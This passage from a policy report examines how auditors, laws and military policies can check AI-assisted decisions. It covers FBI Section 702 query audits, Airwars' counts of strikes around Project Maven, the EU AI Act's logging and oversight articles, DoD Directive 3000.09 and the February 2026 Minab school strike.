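### Searches missing from the log

The figure of 127 errors in 9,089 covers only searches that the system recorded and staff labelled as concerning Americans. To look for mislabelled searches, the auditors drew a random sample of 498 from the other recorded searches. Four broke the rules, and two of those concerned Americans. That is an error rate of 0.8 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2 per cent. In larger reviews, covering 18 field offices and part of headquarters, they found 149 violations among 10,667 searches. Mislabelling accounted for 64 of the violations.

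The most serious gap involved searches that were missing from the log, so auditors could not have found it by sampling the log. The FBI's main search system had a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let staff read the communications of any person on the list, but the system did not record this as a search. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024 and concluded that using it was a search under the law. Staff had probably used it to search for Americans without the required approvals or written reasons. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it after changing the system to record its use.

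Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues that the FBI should need a warrant for such searches, correctly concludes that nobody knows the true totals for 2024 and 2025 or the true compliance rate. However, the missing searches do not show that abuse was common. The Justice Department thinks most of them would have met the legal standard if the original search did, because each one only narrowed that search's results, but it has no historical records to test this.

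The coastal station could have the same problem. If the operator can sort the boats on the screen by nationality and pick some for a closer look, the operator can select suspects that way, even if the software logs only alerts. Auditors should therefore sit beside an operator for a shift and compare everything the operator can do with what appears in the log.

Section 702, the law behind the programme, has since lapsed. The 2024 act renewed it only until April 2026, and Congress later moved the deadline to June. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June. The authority expired the next day, according to Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), and Congress had not renewed it by 17 June. According to The American Prospect, the programme can continue until March 2027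 because the surveillance court recertified it in March 2026. The duty to audit every search for an American was due to end on 20 April 2026. The Inspector General had recommended that the Justice Department continue those audits whatever happened to the law, and the FBI had agreed to keep working with the department on them.

### What auditors need besides a log

The Justice Department's auditors work in the same department as the FBI but not for the FBI. They must report violations to the surveillance court, and the department reports those violations to Congress. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing is less independent and has fewer resources. The Inspector General found the office's staff diligent, but its national security unit had only three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In March 2025, the office's employees learned that it would become part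 of another division. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders trust internal audits less, partly because organisations rarely share the results. At the coastal station, the auditors should not report to the station's commander or to the official who bought the model.

Independent auditors also need enough skill to recognise an error. Justice Department officials said the FBI's internal auditors did not yet know the subject well enough to decide on their own which violations to report to the court. An audit team for a threat assessment system would need someone who can test a model and someone who knows interception law, both with security clearance.

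Auditors need access to the system as well as to its output. The Justice Department's auditors cannot log in to the FBI's search systems, so they depend on the records the FBI sends them each week. Access is even harder if a private supplier runs the model. The station may hold the scores while the supplier keeps the old versions, the training data and the test results. Before signing the contract, the station should secure the right for auditors to examine this material and run their own test cases, because the supplier has less reason to agree afterwards. A supplier with trade secrets to protect could let auditors work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement.

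An audit also depends on someone being obliged to act on its findings. The surveillance court can compel the FBI to act because it must approve the search procedures every year, and its objections led to many of the reforms. The Inspector General can only make recommendations. One was that the FBI record every request to search for a politician or journalist, including those the deputy director refuses. The FBI had recorded only approved requests, so it could not show how often the deputy director had refused one. The FBI declined, saying that a new method of tracking refusals would take extra resources without further protecting privacy. The Inspector General replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. The Inspector General has the better argument, because a record of approvals alone cannot show whether the deputy director applies the same test to everyone.

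Action against staff does not by itself provide a remedy for the people affected. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI considered more than 800 cases of improper searches and found negligence in six. Those six employees temporarily lost access to the data and had to take more training. The 2024 law generally requires the FBI to tell members of Congress when it searches for their names, but it gives other Americans no similar right. People who do not know about a search can hardly complain or ask for a correction. Detroit's audit of past face recognition cases went further toward a remedy, because the police had to pass doubtful cases to prosecutors. For the fishing crew, a remedy might be an apology, payment for the lost catch and a correction to any database that still lists the boat as suspicious.

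### Secrecy and inspectors with clearance

Agencies' need to protect secrets, such as which routes escape the station's alerts, is a strong argument against publishing the files, but a much weaker one against letting auditors with security clearance read them. The Section 702 auditors, the surveillance court and the Inspector General all work with classified material. The Inspector General's public report gives detailed error counts but identifies the FBI's main database only as "System 1".

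Every additional reader could leak information, so the objection still partly holds. Sampling reduces this risk because an inspector who needs only 299 files does not have to take away 10,000.

The greater weakness of secret inspection is that the public has to trust the inspectors. They depend on the agency for information and may come to share its outlook. The agency may also influence what they publish, as the FBI could when it reviewed the Inspector General's draft for classified material. Even important findings can stay secret. According to The American Prospect, it was The New York Times that brought to light the March 2026 ruling, in which the judge objected to filter tools at agencies with access to the raw data. A reasonable compromise is to keep the individual files secret but publish the standard, the sample size, the number and kinds of errors, and the agency's response.

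### Counting strikes from outside

People without clearance or access to logs can still examine the results of decisions. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the US military began using Project Maven's software at an airbase there to detect people and vehicles in drone video. The military does not normally reveal which strikes the software assisted, so the comparison covers all of them.

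Airwars builds a record of each strike, largely from local news and social media, and grades the evidence that civilians came to harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
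| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose threefold mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate per strike accounts for 19 of the 79 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to somewhat over 30 in 153, but this rise could also be due to chance.

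The rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Roughly the last nine months of the "before" period therefore fell under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would better separate the effects of the two changes, but it would leave few strikes in the "before" group.

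It is fair to conclude that there is no evidence Maven made strikes safer for civilians. This matters because supporters of military AI often promise greater precision. However, the analysis does not show that Maven caused more deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

The counts are uncertain. Local reporters may miss deaths in areas that al-Shabaab controls, or be unable to tell a fighter from a farmer. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at between 91 and 167, whereas US forces have confirmed five. The true number could lie outside Airwars' range, but external evidence has sometimes proved more accurate than official denials. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records that the US military denied for a year that its strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 had killed civilians, then admitted that it had. In August 2026, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts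 killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* reported a similar admission about two attacks in Yemen that Airwars had documented.

The El Buur case also shows the limits of outside evidence. Relatives and reporters could establish that a woman and her child had died, but only the military had the records needed to judge the decision to strike. Its investigators found that the strike had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). An outside auditor with the same records could have asked whether those procedures were good enough.

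Outsiders may not know that AI played a part. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The software's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. A survivor named Barakat says he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. It has also withheld its report on the Minab school strike.

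Outsiders have had less official information about strikes in Somalia since 2025, when US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). If the command published a yes or no for each strike on whether AI had helped to find the target, Airwars could compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules. Publishing this information a year late would probably remove most of its value to al-Shabaab.

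## What laws and military policies require

A reviewer can count only on the records that a coastal station is required to keep, and those depend on who runs the station. If police or border guards in an EU country run it, EU law governs at least part of their work. If the navy runs it with the same software, hardly any of that law applies, and the main rules are the armed forces' own policies.

### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

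The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including remote biometric identification (software that recognises people at a distance) and several uses by police and border agencies. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems that an organisation supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor that runs threat-assessment software for the navy. If the police later adopt the navy's software to look for smugglers, the act can apply to them.

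Even then, it may not apply in full to the boat case. The entries for police and border agencies in Annex III mostly concern software that assesses, profiles or identifies people. A model that scores vessels by their radar tracks might therefore not count as high-risk, whereas one that also recognised the crew's faces would, even though the crew would lose the same night's work in both cases.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the regulation moved the starting date for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

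### Who has to explain

Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Its instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy and known limits, and how to collect and read its logs. The article does not require a particular kind of explanation, so either a heat map or a list of Shapley values might be acceptable.

Article 86 also entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a decision significantly affects and harms them. They can ask what role a high-risk system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. If the station's software were high-risk, the fishing crew could use this right to learn that an alert led to the interception. The police could probably answer without knowing why the model gave 0.87. National or EU law can restrict the right, and may well do so for police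 work.

The main US military text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the technology and data behind these weapons to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Under the last phrase, staff must be able to explain the technology, but the system does not have to give reasons for each output.

The directive also repeats the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which date from February 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and requires auditable methods, data sources and design documents. This is narrower than requiring decisions to be traceable, because a unit could meet the principle with trained staff and good design documents while keeping no record of why its software flagged a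 particular vehicle.

In 2021, NATO members agreed on a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with review procedures at NATO or national level. The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 policy on dependable AI, builds on a principle that relevant people must understand both a system and its outputs. Because it covers outputs, the British principle is closer to what a reviewer of a single decision needs. But the words "appropriately" and "relevant" leave the armed forces to decide how much understanding is enough, and for whom. Neither Article 13 nor the Pentagon's directive requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful.

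### Who has to confirm

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. It mentions over-reliance, which it calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems, the act does not prescribe a particular confirmation step.

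The exception is remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) bars a deployer from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second approval adds little if the second reviewer tends to follow the first.

However, the two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can most easily lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. A country could therefore require two people to check a match at a company that guards a port but only one at a police station.

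The act partly makes up for this by involving an outside authority. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage to find a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from an administrative body whose decisions a court can review. They do not need authorisation to first identify a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit would probably have been exempt for this reason. Another rule in the same article would have helped Williams more, because it bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a match.

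The Pentagon's directive contains no comparable step. It requires designers to make sure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never had a clear definition, so a click after 20 seconds might or might not satisfy it. The directive also requires screens that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status, so the missing warnings on the *Gettysburg* would be relevant to a review under it.

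### Who has to log, and for how long

Logging is the AI Act's most concrete duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks, letting providers monitor a system after its sale, and letting deployers monitor its operation. VDE does not list reconstructing an individual disputed decision, although the same entries may help with it.

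For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) sets a minimum, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces:

| The log must contain | What a reviewer can learn | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The start and end of each use | When the system was running | When an alert appeared and how long anyone looked at it |
| The reference database | Which watchlist the system searched | The list's contents, if the police have deleted it |
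| The input data that led to a match | The image behind the alert | Images of wanted people whom the system missed |
| The people who verified the result | Whom to question | What each of them saw and concluded, and in what order |

The list does not include the similarity score, the threshold or the model version. A reviewer could argue that the general rule covers them, since nobody can monitor a system's performance without knowing which version was running. But the log could meet the specific minimum and still not show whether the two people checked the match separately, because it would record only their names.

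*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. Current logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors, but many serious failures happen because people are confused about who was supposed to do what, or because nobody exercised oversight. The paper concludes that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together. It describes the gap convincingly, and the station's log would have the same gap if it left out the operator's screen and actions. The legal conclusion is less certain, because the article requires logging of events "relevant" to its three purposes and no court has settled how far that extends.

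The provider has to build the logging function. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. If the station used a model on its supplier's servers, each might hold part of the record, so the contract should specify who keeps which part.

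Six months is a short time to keep logs for a retrospective audit. Auditors who came every 1 January might find no logs from before July. A station that plans yearly audits could reasonably argue that a suitable retention period is at least a year, plus the time the audit takes.

European police have had another logging duty for longer, under Article 25 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive. National law must require police to log when they collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in automated systems. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time, and as far as possible who was involved. Countries could delay the duty for some older systems until 6 May 2026 at the latest.

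If police at the station looked up the boat's owner in a register, Article 25 would apply even if the scoring model were not high-risk, but it would not require them to save the score. The article lets police use the logs only to check that processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to protect the data and for criminal proceedings, so they probably could not use them to rank operators by speed. It does not specify how long the logs must be kept.

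The United Kingdom copied the duty into its own law, but in 2025 Parliament dropped the requirement to log the justification. The government argued that someone who misuses a database is unlikely to enter an honest reason. This argument is fair for deliberate misuse but weaker for honest mistakes, since written reasons helped auditors of the FBI's Section 702 searches see where staff had misunderstood the standard.

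Engineers will also need a shared format for these logs. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, is meant to give detailed guidance on AI system logging. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* described it as a draft in August 2025. The standard would be voluntary even when finished. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a European standard can be presumed to comply with the law, but only after the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

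### Who has to audit

The AI Act divides responsibility for checking AI systems among several organisations. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. Deployers must monitor the systems in operation and warn the provider of risks, although police do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and investigate. A data protection authority normally fills that role for police and border uses.

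None of these duties requires a regular audit of individual decisions, such as drawing 299 alerts at random each year and comparing the operator's decisions with a stated standard. A regulator could ask for such an audit, but a station with no complaints or reported incidents might never have one.

Under the US military directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, sets standards for collecting data after a system enters service. The director also helps arrange monitoring so that changes in the software or its surroundings lead to new tests. This monitoring could reveal that a model had become less accurate, but the directive does not require anyone to sample operators' approvals.

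*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The survey behind the report included projects on target recognition, and officials told the GAO that projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The finding shows that outsiders can inspect compliance with an internal policy, although the GAO can only recommend changes.

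### Whether Directive 3000.09 reaches decision support

An audit under the directive is also possible only if the directive applies to the system. The directive covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities.

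The directive may or may not cover software that recommends targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions such as identifying possible targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising those selected. The directive clearly applies if a drone's own weapon software performs these functions. It is less clear whether it applies to a separate program that analyses intelligence at a headquarters.

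The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel needed to make them self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that Maven is related equipment because it passes fire orders to artillery units. The opposing argument is that Maven serves many different weapons, each of which can fire without it. Excluding Maven from the definition seems more natural if it only ranks targets, but the case for including it becomes stronger as the software takes over more of the steps between ranking a target and firing.

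CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software chain as a weapon system, but acknowledges that this would require a new definition. That supports the view that the current definition does not clearly cover such software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. The directive applies the ethical principles to AI in weapons and tells officials to issue guidance on testing it.

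Even if Maven counted as a semi-autonomous weapon system, it would not need the approval by senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons. It would still have to meet the general requirements on testing, human judgement and auditable technology. The directive almost certainly would not cover the coastal station's model, which sends a patrol and controls no weapon.

The directive may change soon. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and argued for tightening the definitions instead of replacing them. The January 2023 edition appears to be the latest published.

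The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not mention explanations or decision logs, but it does require agencies to make sure that no company can materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help a reviewer, because an agency that enforced it would have to keep track of model versions. The memorandum also cancelled the Biden-era National Security Memorandum-25 and its accompanying guidance, which had required agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact AI.

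### The defence authorisation bill for 2027

A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. Many aim to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards and frameworks.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026, after the strike on the school in Minab. It was the first draft for that fiscal year to address targeting records. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would require systems to let human operators supervise them, give the operators adequate monitoring data and let them intervene or end an operation. The systems would also have to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". The draft also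 calls for the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee evidently saw record-keeping as compatible with rapid adoption.

The requirement on records would cover much of the system's data and computations. Its usefulness would depend on what "logic" means. A Pentagon lawyer might read it as the model version and the threshold, or as an explanation of each score, which might not accurately reflect how the system computed it. The requirement's wording does not clearly include what the operator saw or why the operator approved the target.

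The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would let reviewers look for patterns before anyone was killed. It would contain only events that somebody had noticed and reported, so it could not replace a random sample. The chief weapons tester, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds, would be responsible for most of the testing.

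According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, contributed a provision on human responsibility for lethal force. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1* includes a smaller measure, a pilot programme to test commercial technology for authenticating who authorised a consequential action. Better authentication would show who authorised the action, but not whether that person had looked at the evidence.

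*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Provisions often change or disappear when the two chambers negotiate, so the Senate committee's draft is evidence of what some legislators wanted but does not establish what the military will have to do.

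### Legal force and outside inspection

Australia's defence department adopted an AI policy of its own in March 2026. Like JSP 936, it is a departmental policy and not an act of parliament. The main texts differ in legal force and in who outside the organisation can check compliance:

| Text | Legal force | Who can inspect from outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III systems | Law, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | National authorities, usually data protection authorities for police use |
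| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | Law, through national statutes | Data protection authorities, which can demand the logs |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds Pentagon staff, but the Pentagon can change it | Congress and the GAO |
| JSP 936 | Its first part binds defence staff | Parliament and the National Audit Office |
| Australia's Defence AI policy | Departmental policy | Parliament and the Auditor-General |
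| NATO's principle | Political commitment by member states | No inspector of its own |

An officer who ignores an internal policy can face serious consequences, but a fishing crew or a bereaved family usually cannot sue just because a military unit broke its own policy. NSPM-11 expressly rules out such suits over its own provisions. The legislature's auditors are therefore the main outside check, and they choose what to audit according to their own priorities.

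### Whether civilian duties should extend to armed forces

Under these rules, a European police force will have stricter record-keeping duties for a face match than a navy has for software that helps choose what to fire at, even though the software may be the same. The difference is hard to justify by the stakes, since firing at the wrong target can kill many people, which is far worse than the night in a cell that can follow a wrong match.

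The EU AI Act excludes military AI partly for legal reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's introduction describes international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. Under that law, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A reviewer can use this as a standard, but the Protocol does not require planners to log the software's output or keep it for a set time, so the reviewer may have no evidence of whether they met it. National parliaments could require such logs without changing the EU's powers.

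Speed is a common objection, but witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September drew a different conclusion from it, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. If decisions come faster than people can check them, records become more important because the checking has to happen afterwards.

The need for speed is a weak argument against logging. Even in 1988, the *Vincennes* recorded its radar data during a battle. Logging is harder on small drones, because an enemy may jam their links or destroy them along with their logs. Most decision support runs on servers, where neither problem is likely to prevent logging.

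The objection is stronger against confirmation steps. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for two people to reach separate conclusions. The Pentagon's directive already exempts some defensive systems from senior review if they protect people from sudden or massed attacks. A military version of the two-person rule could exempt the same situations and still require a full log.

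A second check of planned strikes requires enough staff. At the Israeli army's rate of almost 430 targets a day, having two people spend 20 minutes each on every target would take about 287 hours of work a day, or 36 people on eight-hour shifts. An army that can attack that many targets can staff those shifts, though the reviewers would need suitable training. If a sudden surge in targets overwhelmed them, the armed forces could delay the less urgent strikes.

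Secrecy is a stronger objection, since an enemy could learn from the logs. The AI Act contains a possible model for protecting them. When police or immigration authorities develop a high-risk system themselves, its technical documents stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see them. Armed forces could apply the same arrangement to decision records. NSPM-11 points towards shared standards, since it calls for a policy on national security systems that is as consistent as appropriate with the government's civilian AI guidance.

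Cleared inspectors also need to know the rule they are enforcing. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists a classified annex among the documents due under NSPM-11. If important requirements appear only in that annex, the public can learn that an inspection took place but cannot judge whether the standard was adequate.

Countries often share intelligence with an ally on condition that the ally shows it to nobody else, and this may rule out showing it to the ally's own inspectors. A duty to disclose everything could therefore make countries less willing to share. The log could instead record that an allied report contributed to the decision, with the report's date, stated reliability and a hash of its text. An inspector in the country that supplied the report could then check the original against the hash.

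## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and US target data still described the building as military. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Most of the public evidence about the decision to strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, sometimes through outlets that summarise other outlets' reporting.

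### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The school was also easy to find without satellite images. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

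*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier, but that the people who developed targets did not know, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

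The missing link between the target entry and the 2019 note was a failure of provenance. Someone who already knew about the note could find it, but nothing in the entry led to it.

The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which offered another chance to catch the error. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the office that updated them, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. He said updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

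### Warnings and approval

According to preliminary findings described by The New York Times, officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, created the missiles' coordinates from old data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, and included a code that marked the building as a military target. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against recent satellite images.

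Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams, also summarising CNN, says the messages told commanders that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. It is unclear whether an alert singled out the school building or covered the whole target list, and an officer would bear more responsibility for dismissing a specific alert.

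CENTCOM normally has other checks. Albergotti's sources say the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance and kept on a list that military lawyers examine. Human reviewers would usually look at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. CENTCOM can also check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this procedure on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it for Minab.

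US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, more than twice the daily rate that the Israeli army reported in Gaza in 2023. But the forces had compiled much of the target list over decades, so staff could have done most of the checking before the order came. If comparing old and new images took 20 minutes per target, 42 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. If it took four hours, 100 people would have needed five days. The New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the military commands. "Expediency" may explain why commanders went ahead, but it is a weak excuse because much of the list was already years old.

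A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike hit the school at around 10:45, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. An injured teacher said it hit at about 11:16, in testimony collected by Airwars (2026). The missiles' launch records would probably settle the time, but the United States holds them.

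The death toll also varies by source. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the count by a UN fact-finding mission.

| Source | Killed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168 or 182 | Some reports give 168 as the total, others as the number of children, with 14 adults in addition |
| Iranian officials quoted by The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Most of them children |
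| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child |
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157 | All named, 123 of them children |
| UN fact-finding mission, in September | 157 | |

The lower figures are better supported. The prosecutor's count of 156 replaced the earlier figure of 168 after an investigation that included DNA tests, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of those 156 people.

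### The dispute over AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame. The officials said it probably was not and that human error was more likely. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to compile target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human-led systems.

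In September, officials involved in the investigation gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarises it as a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds that Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence on Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline names only AI as a cause, while the article also names old intelligence and cuts to civilian protection.

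The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders make the decisions, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The wrong database entry was a human failure, and it was years old when the war began. The Pentagon's denial concerns the final decision, so it and Bloomberg's report, cited by EconoTimes, that Maven recommended the site could both be true. Albergotti also says that Maven can suggest targets and help rank them. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he offered no new evidence.

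News reports still conflict on two points. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day, but The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. CNN's sources describe software that warned about old data, whereas Bloomberg's describe staff who waited for a warning from Maven that never came. Perhaps these were separate programs, or the alerts reached commanders but not the staff who prepared the targets. Reviewers should be able to tell which from Maven's logs.

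Most experiments on over-reliance measure whether people accept a wrong answer. If Bloomberg's account is right, CENTCOM staff also assumed that the software had carried out a check that it may never have been designed to do. A screen with no warning looks the same whether the program has checked the data and found no problem or has not checked at all. Showing "not checked since 2013" beside a target would remove that ambiguity.

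Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems amplify existing failures, though AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor, saying that AI that copies current military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. This explanation fits the evidence best. The Belgrade bombing shows that old data can lead to a wrong strike without AI, but faster target development gives people less time to discover that the data is old. The public evidence does not show whether a slower campaign would have spared the school.

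### What happened to the inquiry

After a strike, the US military carries out a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN in July, that the military finished the first two within a week. Those stages cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit its intended target, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's three sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and they called its absence unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

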